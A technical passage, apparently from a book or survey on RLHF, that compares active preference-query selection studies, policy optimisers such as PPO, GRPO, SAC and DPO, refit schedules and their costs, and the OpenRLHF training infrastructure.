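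The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the win rates of the offline and information-directed methods:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. They estimated that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF. The offline experiments stop at 200,000 labels, so the estimate extrapolates the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as were tested.

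Small errors in b make a large difference over such a range. Under this formula, the saving grows with the number of labels as

$$\text{saving} \propto n^{\,b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{offline}}\,-\,1}$$

For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that offline RLHF would eventually win almost every comparison if it had enough labels. If its win rate levels off below the new method's, no number of offline labels would match the new method, and the multiplier would be undefined.

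### Other positive and null results

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), the group behind the Gemma experiments, had already found in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that active selection with Double Thompson Sampling and an epistemic neural network needed far fewer queries than the alternatives. That study improved the reward model while the language model stayed fixed. Zhao and Jun also report consistent improvements over existing selection methods, on real preference datasets and synthetic data. Their measures include reward model accuracy and best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Neither of these measures involves training a policy on the selected comparisons.

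*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested active selection with online DPO and found little or no benefit over random sampling. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and two datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The paper suggests that the policy's own responses are already a good pool to sample from, and that modern language models learn so much in pretraining that a clever selection rule can add little. It tested only one active strategy, so other rules might still work in the same setting.

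Guo and colleagues tested selecting prompts instead of pairs. They used DPO to train policies on either the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance or a random half. On AlpacaEval 2, the policies trained on the high-variance half had a higher length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, in all four combinations of model and dataset. The differences were 1.3, 2.6, 0.2 and 3.4 percentage points. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so sampling error for a single score can be close to two points. Some of these gains may therefore be noise, but their consistent direction is more persuasive than any single gain.

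They also compared preference variance with choosing the prompts that had the largest reward gap between any two responses. Preference variance gave the higher win rate in all six tests, by one to two points. A single badly scored response can give a prompt a large maximum gap, while the variance depends on all the pairs. The gap rules that succeeded in ActiveUltraFeedback chose two responses to a prompt that had already been chosen, so the two results don't conflict.

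Their most striking result is that training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a win rate of 37.0%, while training on the whole dataset peaked at 36.5%. Guo and colleagues describe the dataset's labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues say they came from a judge. More seriously, the comparison didn't include a random 10% of the prompts. The policy trained on everything stopped improving about two-thirds of the way through, so a small random sample might have done nearly as well.

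### Why maximum uncertainty helps in one study and hurts in the other

Asghari and colleagues recommend asking about the pair the reward model is least sure of, but in ActiveUltraFeedback a rule with the same aim produced worse policies than random choice. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 16 responses from the current policy | one response from each of 30 models |
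| Measure of uncertainty | variance of the predicted choice | width of the interval built from separate bounds on each response |
| What the labels train | the reward model that guides the policy | a policy, directly through DPO |
| Source of feedback | simulated teacher built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | ratings from Qwen 3 235B |
| Measure of success | win rate according to the same simulated teacher | four benchmarks |

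The candidate pool probably explains part of the disagreement. When one policy writes all the responses, many of them are nearly identical. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, and the least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A random rule can use a label on a pair like that, while the uncertainty rule compared "positive" with "Neutral." A pool from 30 different models is much more varied, so random pairs are already fairly informative. The uncertainty rule then has fewer uninformative pairs to avoid, and it tends to pick responses from erratic weak models instead.

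Melikidze and colleagues varied the pool and found that it can matter a lot, at least for a gap rule. DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and 0.073 with the 15 smallest. It gained only 0.017 with the 15 largest, because few of their responses were bad enough to make a clear contrast. The team did not repeat the experiment with InfoMax, or with responses from the policy in training. The pool can't be the whole explanation either, because *Random Is Hard to Beat* also used responses from the current policy and its active rule brought little or no gain.

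The other plausible cause is that DPO trains the policy directly on the two compared responses, so the policy learns to imitate the preferred one. InfoMax's preferred responses had an average rating of 3.7, well below the 4.5 for random pairs. A reward model can still learn something useful from a pair it is uncertain about, even if both responses are poor, and the policy then trains on that model's scores for other, better responses.

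Melikidze and colleagues trained both a policy and a reward model on each dataset, so their data allow a partial test. They repeated the experiment with three other sets of prompts. The table shows how far InfoMax was ahead of or behind random choice.

| Prompts | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (60,000) | −0.030 | +0.019 |
| Skywork (80,000) | −0.021 | +0.021 |
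| Both combined (140,000) | −0.026 | +0.031 |
| Tulu 3 (272,000) | −0.032 | −0.054 |

InfoMax did worse than random choice for policies on all four sets. For reward models it did better on three, but by margins close to the noise threshold, and on the largest set it did worse by a much wider margin. This only weakly supports the idea that uncertain pairs suit reward models better than DPO. The results for Double Thompson Sampling are harder to explain, since it did worse than random choice for reward models on all four sets, even though it was the best method for them in Dwaracherla and colleagues' study.

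Results on a related problem give some further support for judging labels by their effect on training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained correct answers for some of a policy's training questions. Training collapsed when they chose the questions at random or based on the distribution of the policy's responses, but not when they chose the questions whose correct answers would change the update most.

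The measure of uncertainty could also matter. InfoMax's separate bounds can overstate the uncertainty about a pair, which Asghari and colleagues' variance rule avoids. The two studies also use different uncertainty networks. Nobody has run both rules on the same pool, so the published data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure of uncertainty.

They also cannot show the effect of the source of feedback. Neither study used human raters. Asghari and colleagues' simulated teacher gives unreliable labels to close pairs, while Melikidze and colleagues' judge always names a winner, even when the average ratings are almost equal. Melikidze and colleagues did find that the labeller affects the policy. A specialised reward model scored higher than their judge on RewardBench 2 (0.839 against 0.744), but in early experiments its labels produced significantly worse policies. They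 did not test whether changing the labeller changes which selection rule performs best.

The measure of success seems the least likely explanation. In ActiveUltraFeedback, InfoMax trailed random choice for DPO policies with or without AlpacaEval 2, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual benchmark. When the simulated teacher that supplied the labels also determines the win rate, the measure could favour a rule that learns that teacher's quirks quickly, though random querying has the same advantage.

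An experiment to settle the question would run three rules (random choice, InfoMax and the variance rule) on both kinds of pool, then use each set of labels for both DPO and reinforcement learning through a reward model. All 12 combinations would share one judge and one set of benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues have released their code and datasets, which should make their half fairly easy to reproduce. Asghari and colleagues used an internal set of prompts and say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. No other group appears to have repeated either study.

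### What the saving costs

Saving labels doesn't always save money. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that writing 30 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt took 600 GPU hours, rating all of them took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. From these figures we can compare two ways of building a dataset:

| | Gap rule on 10,000 prompts | Random choice on 60,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing responses | 100 GPU hours | 40 GPU hours |
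| Rating the chosen pairs | 7 GPU hours | 40 GPU hours |
| Running the selection loop | 5 GPU hours | none |
| Total | 112 GPU hours | 80 GPU hours |

With a machine judge, the gap rule uses a sixth as many labels as random choice and produces a better policy with DPO, but it needs more computation. At a dollar per human comparison, it would save $50,000 in labels, far more than the extra computation would cost. The smaller pool of ten models would reduce the cost of writing responses, and DRTS kept most of its gain with it.

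Active selection is easier to add to online reinforcement learning. Asghari and colleagues' online method already generates 16 responses to each prompt and trains the policy on the best- and worst-scoring ones, so choosing a more informative pair from the same 16 requires adding only the small uncertainty heads.

The label counts also leave out the labels used to train other models. The backbone that ActiveUltraFeedback uses for selection comes from a strong existing reward model, and Guo and colleagues' method needs a trained reward model before it can rank prompts. A team working on medical questions or in a less common language may not have a suitable reward model. Its selection rule would then start with much less information about which responses are good, and neither study measured how much of the label saving would remain.

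## Choosing the policy optimiser

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a reward that a programmer has fixed in advance. In preference learning, the reward is a model's estimate, which may change as new comparisons arrive and is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have compared. As the optimiser changes the policy, it tends to move the policy's behaviour away from those comparisons, where the estimate is less reliable.

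Standard optimisers also ignore a feedback loop. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that when developers retrain the reward model on the policy's own outputs, the policy influences its future reward. PPO and REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, treat the reward model as fixed. A policy that took the retraining into account would instead maximise

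$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\rangle$$

Here I(x,y) is how the reward model's parameters would shift if response y had more weight in its training data, and ḡ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the policy's average reward. If the reward model overrates some responses, labelling more of them would lower their scores, so the second term is negative and the policy is rewarded less for writing them.

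Without that term, the policy shifts toward responses that the reward model overrates, and Gauthier and colleagues find that retraining can then entrench the reward model's errors. In their small-scale experiments, entrenchment was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. Adding an approximation of the missing term as a penalty prevented the problem in a pipeline with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The derivation assumes that the reward model has a unique best fit to its data, which neural networks generally lack, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

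The main families of optimiser differ in what they need from the reward model:

| Optimiser | What it trains on | What it needs from the reward model | When the reward model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | fresh samples | scores on a stable scale | its value model has to catch up |
| REINFORCE, RLOO | fresh samples | scores on a stable scale | the next batch uses the new scores |
| GRPO | several fresh samples per prompt | relative scores within each group | the next batch uses the new scores |
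| SAC | all stored experience | a reward for every step | someone has to relabel the stored experience |
| DPO, IPO, SimPO | labelled pairs | nothing | not applicable |

### Methods that use fresh samples

PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO are on-policy methods, which means that they learn from samples the policy has just produced. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook's chapter on optimisers, gives the update they share:

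$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes response y more likely, and the number Ψ sets how far to move that way. A negative Ψ makes the response less likely. The algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate Ψ and how they limit the size of each update.

The simplest choice for Ψ is the reward itself, but then the arbitrary zero point matters. If all the rewards are positive, every sampled response gets a push upwards, and the policy learns only from some pushes being larger than others. Subtracting a baseline b, an estimate of the typical reward for the prompt, reduces this noise without changing the average update:

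$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y|x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that the baseline can change the direction of the update if the samples come from an earlier policy rather than the current one.

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples several responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. For four responses to the same prompt, the results are:

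| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ψ under RLOO | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2.00 |
| Ψ under GRPO | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Adding 5 to every reward changes neither RLOO's nor GRPO's advantages. If a retrained reward model gives scores a tenth as large, RLOO's advantages also shrink to a tenth, while GRPO's stay the same. The KL coefficient therefore needs less retuning with GRPO each time the reward model is retrained.

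PPO estimates the baseline with a value model, which predicts the reward from the text so far. Lambert notes that for language models this adds another large model to train to a setup that already includes the policy, the reward model and the frozen reference policy. When the reward model changes, the value model's predictions still reflect the old reward until it has trained on the new one. REINFORCE-type methods don't use a value model, so they need less memory and avoid this lag.

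PPO also reuses each batch for several updates, and limits how far they can move the policy. If ρ is the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability at sampling time, and A estimates how much better the action was than average, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)$$

Lee and colleagues set PPO's clipping parameter c to 0.4 in their B-Pref benchmark. With this value, the objective stops increasing with a good action's probability once the action is 40% more likely than when the policy took it. This keeps the policy close to the behaviour that the reward model has just scored within each batch, but the policy can still move a long way over many batches.

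Engineers can swap one on-policy method for another quite easily, because all of them use scores for fresh samples. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with its own method, DPPO, which limits policy updates differently, using the same 8-billion-parameter reward model for both. DPPO reached a higher learned reward, faster, with both a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy. A higher learned reward doesn't establish that people would prefer the result, but the Qwen policy also scored an 80.9% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is some outside evidence that the gain was real.

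The KL penalty can interfere with changes to the reward model, though. Some researchers add an exploration bonus to the reward model's training so that it gives higher scores to unfamiliar responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that one common bonus has no effect on a policy trained with the usual KL penalty. The reward model can increase this bonus by adding the same constant to every score for a prompt, which doesn't change the best policy. The paper instead makes the bonus depend on the reference policy's probabilities, so a developer can't design the bonus separately from the optimiser's penalty.

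### Reusing old experience

On-policy methods discard their samples after a few updates, which is wasteful when a simulated robot needs millions of steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy method. It stores the agent's experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it many times. SAC learns a function Q that predicts the future reward from taking action a in state s, by minimising

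$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2$$

where r is the stored reward, V̄(s') is the estimated value of the next state and γ discounts later rewards.

Rewards stored in a replay buffer become outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose the reward model scored a stumbling step at 0.9 early in training and would now score it at −0.2. The buffer still contains 0.9, so the Q-function continues to overvalue stumbling. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using on-policy methods.

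*PEBBLE* keeps stored rewards up to date by recalculating the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. In an ablation on Quadruped, this relabelling significantly improved performance, and PEBBLE's initial exploration without feedback improved it further. SAC can also learn from the steps collected during that exploration, once they have rewards, whereas PPO has to discard them.

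Relabelling takes little compute when the reward model is a small per-step network. It would be more awkward with a sequence model such as PrefMMT, because the buffer would have to store the steps preceding each step. A large language model used as the reward model would have to be rerun on every stored response. Language-model pipelines also gain less from relabelling, since the policy can generate new responses without a simulator.

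SAC needs rewards on a steady scale as well. It maximises the reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, so doubling every reward halves the relative weight of the bonus, much as it does for the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues kept each reward between −1 and 1 by passing the reward model's output through a bounded function.

### PEBBLE against PrefPPO

The original PEBBLE experiments compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, a version of the 2017 system that uses PPO. On three simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, with up to 2,100 comparisons, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also differed in its initial exploration and its query selection rule, so these results don't isolate the effect of the optimiser.

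Lee and colleagues ran a fairer test in B-Pref. They gave both systems the same kind of exploration phase and the same disagreement rule, and tuned each one separately for every task. The tasks were two from locomotion (Walker and Quadruped) and two for a robot arm (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole). Six simulated teachers answered the queries:

- one that always picked the clip with the higher true reward
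- one that chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities
- one that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time
- one that skipped pairs in which both clips were poor
- one that called similar clips equal
- one that gave more weight to the end of each clip, so that a step ten steps from the end counted only about a third as much as the last

Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the scores, which reduces the influence of unusual runs. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most settings, with especially large gains on the robot arm tasks, but both often did badly with the teachers that gave wrong or random answers.

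Besides the optimiser, the two systems differed in network size on the locomotion tasks and in how often they collected feedback. Some of these differences are unavoidable, because settings that suit SAC can be poor for PPO. The result supports choosing SAC with relabelling for simulated control, but the published gap is between two tuned systems, so it can't be attributed to the optimiser alone.

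The optimiser also affects which queries are available. A policy trained on the current reward model tends to repeat the same few behaviours, so people see pairs that are hard to tell apart. *PB2* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) addresses this by training several SAC policies at once. One maximises only the learned reward, while the others earn a bonus for behaving recognisably differently, as long as their reward stays above a set fraction of the first policy's.

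In simulated tests, this made the comparisons easier to judge and the system more robust to errors on close pairs. Giving each policy a different member of a reward ensemble, without the bonus, worked about as well as ignoring uncertainty, because the members had become too similar to produce different behaviour. The drawback of the method is that it requires training several policies instead of one.

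### DeepMind's online update

Asghari and colleagues' Gemma experiments used a variant of REINFORCE that has to cope with a reward model that changes after every 64 comparisons. For a prompt X and responses Y and Y′, Asghari and colleagues change the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p(Y\succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(Y|X)\;-\;\beta\sum_{\ell}\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)_\ell$$

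The signal starts from the predicted probability that Y beats Y′, minus one half, so it is positive for the likely winner and negative for the likely loser. The constant ε is a small positive number called an "affirmative nudge". The sum adds up the KL penalties at each token ℓ of the response.

The penalty pulls the policy towards an "anchor", whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's own:

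$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

With η = 0.99, for example, the starting parameters would still make up about 37% of the anchor after 100 updates and almost none of it after 1,000. The usual penalty limits how far the policy can move from a fixed reference, whereas this one mostly limits how fast it moves. A policy that improves steadily can therefore end up far from where it started, so the reward model has to keep learning from the policy's new responses.

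The KL divergence is also reversed relative to the standard objective. It is largest when the policy gives very little probability to tokens that are likely under the anchor, so it mainly discourages the policy from dropping outputs it used to produce.

The system uses every pair in both orders. If s is the predicted probability minus one half, the reward part of the two updates adds up to

$$s\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(Y) - \nabla\log\pi(Y')\big] + \epsilon\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(Y) + \nabla\log\pi(Y')\big]$$

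The first part moves probability from the worse response to the better one, and the second makes both more likely. Asghari and colleagues don't publish the value of ε. If it were 0.05, the signals would be:

| Reward gap | Better and worse response without ε | Better and worse response with ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.231 and −0.231 | +0.281 and −0.181 |
| 0.1 | +0.025 and −0.025 | +0.075 and +0.025 |

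So with a clear winner, the constant slightly softens the penalty on the loser, and with a close pair it reinforces both responses.

Without the added constant, performance rose for a number of batches and then collapsed. The researchers call this "tanking" and say it is common in earlier online methods. They also tried keeping a checkpoint from before the collapse and lowering the learning rate, but each led to a lower win rate than adding the constant.

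Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the constant works. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* shows that, in theory, adding a constant to the signal has no effect on average when the samples come straight from the current policy. Their sampler, however, picks only among the five most likely tokens at each step, and the update then uses the best- and worst-scoring of 16 responses. Making these responses more likely therefore shifts probability towards text the sampler would produce.

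That could matter because a negative signal only makes a response less likely, and the lost probability can shift to any other response, including nonsense. This explanation is a guess, but repeating the experiment with unrestricted sampling and random pairs would test it. Anyone using the constant in a different optimiser should expect to retune it, since its effect probably depends on how the pipeline chooses its samples.

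### Training without a reward model

DPO and its relatives avoid a changing reward by having no separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but calculates each response's reward, r_θ(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), from the policy's own probabilities. IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that pushes the gap between the two responses' rewards towards a fixed value. SimPO drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the response's length. All of these methods need only the labelled pairs, so they use less memory than PPO and have no reinforcement learning loop to tune. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) estimates that training with PPO takes four to eight times the resources.

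However, these methods depend more on the data. PPO trains the policy on scores for whatever it writes, while DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) therefore predicts that DPO will do worse when the pairs cover few kinds of response or differ from what the policy now writes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that DPO is more likely to fit wrong labels, because no separate reward model smooths them out first.

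Developers can reduce the coverage problem by collecting new pairs from the policy as it trains. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that this can exponentially reduce the extra data needed to make up for poor coverage, compared with using pairs from the starting policy alone. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that relying too heavily on the policy's own responses can destabilise DPO and sharply reduce performance.

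### Whether to keep the reward model separate

The best argument for merging the two models comes from Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, which appeared at ICLR 2026. When a pipeline picks queries to improve a separate reward model, the reinforcement learning step may fail to turn that improvement into a better policy. Lin and colleagues instead treat the policy as the reward model and choose the pair that would teach it most:

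$$\max_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2}\ \big\lVert \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

The gradients describe how the policy's parameters affect the reward of each response, and V records the directions that earlier queries have covered. The rule therefore favours pairs whose gradients differ in directions that earlier queries haven't covered.

They also show that the best training data depends on the policy. They fine-tuned one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on two different sets of demonstrations, then trained both versions with DPO on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest, which a selection rule that doesn't depend on the policy can't account for.

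In the main experiments, ActiveDPO picked 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs in each round, using three language models and two datasets. It reached a higher average reward than random selection and two other active rules. All four methods trained with DPO, so the gain supports the selection rule but doesn't show whether DPO beats a pipeline with a reward model. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the trained models, on only 100 prompts. Lin and colleagues note that the differences between selection methods tend to shrink with larger models.

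Asghari and colleagues cite ActiveDPO among the promising methods that update the policy directly. Their own best attempt without a reward model improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was well behind their online method with one. They don't describe which methods they tried or how much they tuned them, so the result is weaker evidence than a direct test of ActiveDPO would be.

Their update does show what a separate reward model can add. After each batch of 64 comparisons, the policy trains on the compared pair and on the best and worst of the 16 responses to the same prompt. It then trains on two more pairs for each of 64 further prompts, with no new comparisons at that step. The policy therefore trains on four pairs per label, and the reward model determines the preferred response in each. DPO would train on only the labelled pair. The uncertainty heads that choose the next query can also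 be attached to the reward model.

### Controlled comparisons

PPO and DPO are hard to compare fairly because they use different information. *DDO-RM* (2026) argues that a method with a reward model should be compared with another that has the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. DPO is still a useful reference point, but if it performs worse than a pipeline that scores thousands of extra responses, that doesn't show that its loss function is worse.

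Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran one of the more tightly controlled studies. It used a single codebase and one model family, Qwen 2.5, and measured accuracy on the school maths benchmark GSM8K. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO. The table shows two of the four model sizes, in percent:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
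| Starting model | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | not run |
| GSPO | 39.6 | not run |
| CISPO | 5.2 | not run |

SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at the smaller size, but the other two GRPO variants, which Li stopped earlier, did worse than DPO, and CISPO failed outright. The choice between GRPO variants mattered more than the choice between reinforcement learning and DPO. None of 20 DPO variants was significantly better than plain DPO at the smaller size. SimPO was the worst of the preference-pair methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, so a ranking from small models may not hold for larger ones.

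These differences nearly disappeared on a harder maths benchmark, where the five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another. Much of the GSM8K gap probably reflects whether a model formats its answer as the test requires. Maths problems also have checkable answers, so the study gives little information about how well each method works with an imperfect learned reward.

The evidence on open-ended dialogue is thinner. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response 42 times and the DPO model's 30 times, with 28 ties. If those are counts from 100 prompts, a split of 42 to 30 could easily be due to chance.

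*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* summarises two studies from 2024. In one, PPO came out ahead once the researchers tuned it carefully. In the other, switching from DPO to PPO improved results by 2.5%, while better preference data improved them by 8%. A team that already has good preference pairs can therefore reasonably start with DPO and spend any further budget on better comparisons before PPO. The case for a separate reward model is stronger when labels are scarce and the policy will keep generating new responses, because the reward model can score the unlabelled ones.

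## Scheduling the loop and running it on real hardware

A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the labelled examples, so the schedule has to limit how far the policy moves before new comparisons arrive. That limit depends partly on hardware and staffing, because the parts of the loop run at very different speeds. A simulated teacher labels comparisons immediately, while a small team of people can take months to use up a label budget.

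### Spreading comparisons over training

Christiano and colleagues tested the simplest schedule in their 2017 ablations. They collected every comparison at the beginning and added none while training the policy. A simulated teacher answered 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,000 for each Atari game. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. An untrained player constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so early clips probably contain much more information about losing than about winning.

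Their standard schedule starts with a burst of comparisons and then slows down. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. In Atari it was 500 of 5,500, and the reward model trained on those for 200 epochs before the policy began learning, to reduce the risk that the policy would pick up bad habits it couldn't unlearn. After T frames, the Atari system asked for new comparisons at a rate roughly proportional to

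$$\frac{5\times10^6}{T + 5\times10^6}$$

so the rate halves by 5 million frames and drops to a tenth by 45 million.

The exact shape of the schedule seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues compared a decaying schedule like this one with uniform and increasing schedules, using the same total number of queries for each. The first session was twice as large under the decaying schedule as under the uniform one, and half as large under the increasing one. Over ten runs per schedule, neither the decaying nor the increasing schedule brought a big gain over the uniform one on most tasks. This fits the 2017 result, since all three spread the comparisons over training. But Lee and colleagues tested only PEBBLE with an error-free teacher, and PEBBLE explores before any labels are collected, which probably makes the timing of early labels less important. A uniform schedule is a reasonable default.

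Early evidence for language models came from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week, then had crowdworkers talk to the new policies and compare them. They call this online training, but it is periodic collection with short rounds. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

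The resulting models beat those trained on the original dataset, but they also had about 20% more data and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained policies with identical settings on two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came from the initial models, and the other was an equal mixture of data from the initial models, best-of-N sampling, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful for training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling.

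### What refitting costs

Shorter rounds keep the reward model closer to the current policy. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic collection gains more over offline collection as the rounds get shorter, but the computation grows too. Their periodic method retrains the policy as well as the reward model after each round. Because each refit of the reward model uses all the comparisons so far, n comparisons in R equal rounds mean processing this many in total:

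$$\frac{n(R+1)}{2}$$

*Balancing the Budget* gives a rough price for this. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA adapters on 10,000 school maths examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour. That comes to $0.000175 per example, about 17 times the figure printed in the paper. For 200,000 comparisons, the formula gives:

| Comparisons between refits | Refits | Comparisons processed | Approximate cost |
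|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | $35 |
| 25,000 | 8 | 900,000 | $160 |
| 2,500 | 80 | 8.1 million | $1,400 |
| 64 | 3,125 | 313 million | $55,000 |

The true costs would be several times higher, because a preference pair contains two full responses, and retraining the policy each time costs even more. Eight refits are still cheap compared with 200,000 human labels at a dollar each, but refitting after every 64 comparisons would be unaffordable. Incremental updates avoid this expense because the reward model processes each comparison about once, however often it updates, but they risk the collapse described earlier.

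When comparisons are collected periodically, a reward model's accuracy on new ones can fall even if it doesn't need refitting, because good responses are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model, trained on all their data, was 74% accurate on held-out comparisons from the initial models but only 67% accurate on those from the weekly policies. A better test of whether to refit is to fit a copy of the reward model on some of the new comparisons and check whether it beats the old model on the rest.

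### Dividing the work among processes

A language-model pipeline that uses PPO holds four large models: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference policy and the value model. It usually also includes a generation engine, a program for fast text generation, with its own copy of the policy. OpenRLHF, a widely used open-source framework, runs these as separate components. It uses Ray to assign them to GPUs, vLLM to generate responses and DeepSpeed to train.

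Generation takes most of the training time. The OpenRLHF developers put its share at 80%, and *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it often exceeds 90%. At 80%, doubling the speed of generation shortens a training step by 40%, while doubling the speed of everything else saves only 10%.

Memory is the other constraint. Suppose each model has 8 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, which take up 16 GB. A model in training also needs a gradient and two running averages for each parameter, which add at least 48 GB.

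| Memory in GB | PPO | GRPO or REINFORCE | The same without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in training | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Generation engine's copy | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Reward model | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Reference policy | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Value model in training | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 176 | 112 | 96 |

Real totals are higher, because generation and training also need working memory. OpenRLHF can place the models on different GPUs or let them share, freeing each model's memory while another runs. Setting the KL coefficient to zero eliminates the reference policy, but this saves only 16 GB and removes the main safeguard against overoptimisation.

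After each policy update, the trainer must copy the new weights into the generation engine, which runs as a separate process. The engine sends its responses back to the trainer, and OpenRLHF passes them as token IDs instead of converting them to text and back. According to OpenRLHF's *Design Paradigm*, that conversion is the most common source of subtle bugs in RLHF, such as mismatched templates. Passing token IDs doesn't prevent these bugs with every reward model, though. A custom reward function in OpenRLHF receives text, and the reward model can also run on a separate server that the trainer contacts over HTTP. This makes it easy to use a judge or a reward model from another family, but the engineer still has to apply the right template.

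### Independent choices in OpenRLHF and AlignTune

OpenRLHF lets engineers set the algorithm, execution mode and pipeline independently. The algorithm can be PPO, GRPO, RLOO or a variant of REINFORCE. The execution mode can be single-turn, where the policy writes one response, or multi-turn, where it interacts with a tool or environment over several steps. The pipeline can be synchronous or asynchronous. All of these produce or consume the same record of tokens, log-probabilities and rewards, so an engineer can add an algorithm without changing the code that collects responses.

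The developers write that every combination of algorithm and execution mode is valid, which means that the code runs but not that the policy learns equally well. They warn that asynchronous training may affect convergence, and recommend it only for a recipe that already works synchronously. GRPO needs several responses per prompt. In September 2026 the developers added FlashREINFORCE, an algorithm specifically for asynchronous training with one response per prompt.

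These settings cover only policy training. OpenRLHF's standard commands train the reward model in one run and the policy in another, which amounts to offline collection. A team that wants periodic collection has to alternate the two runs and gather comparisons in between.

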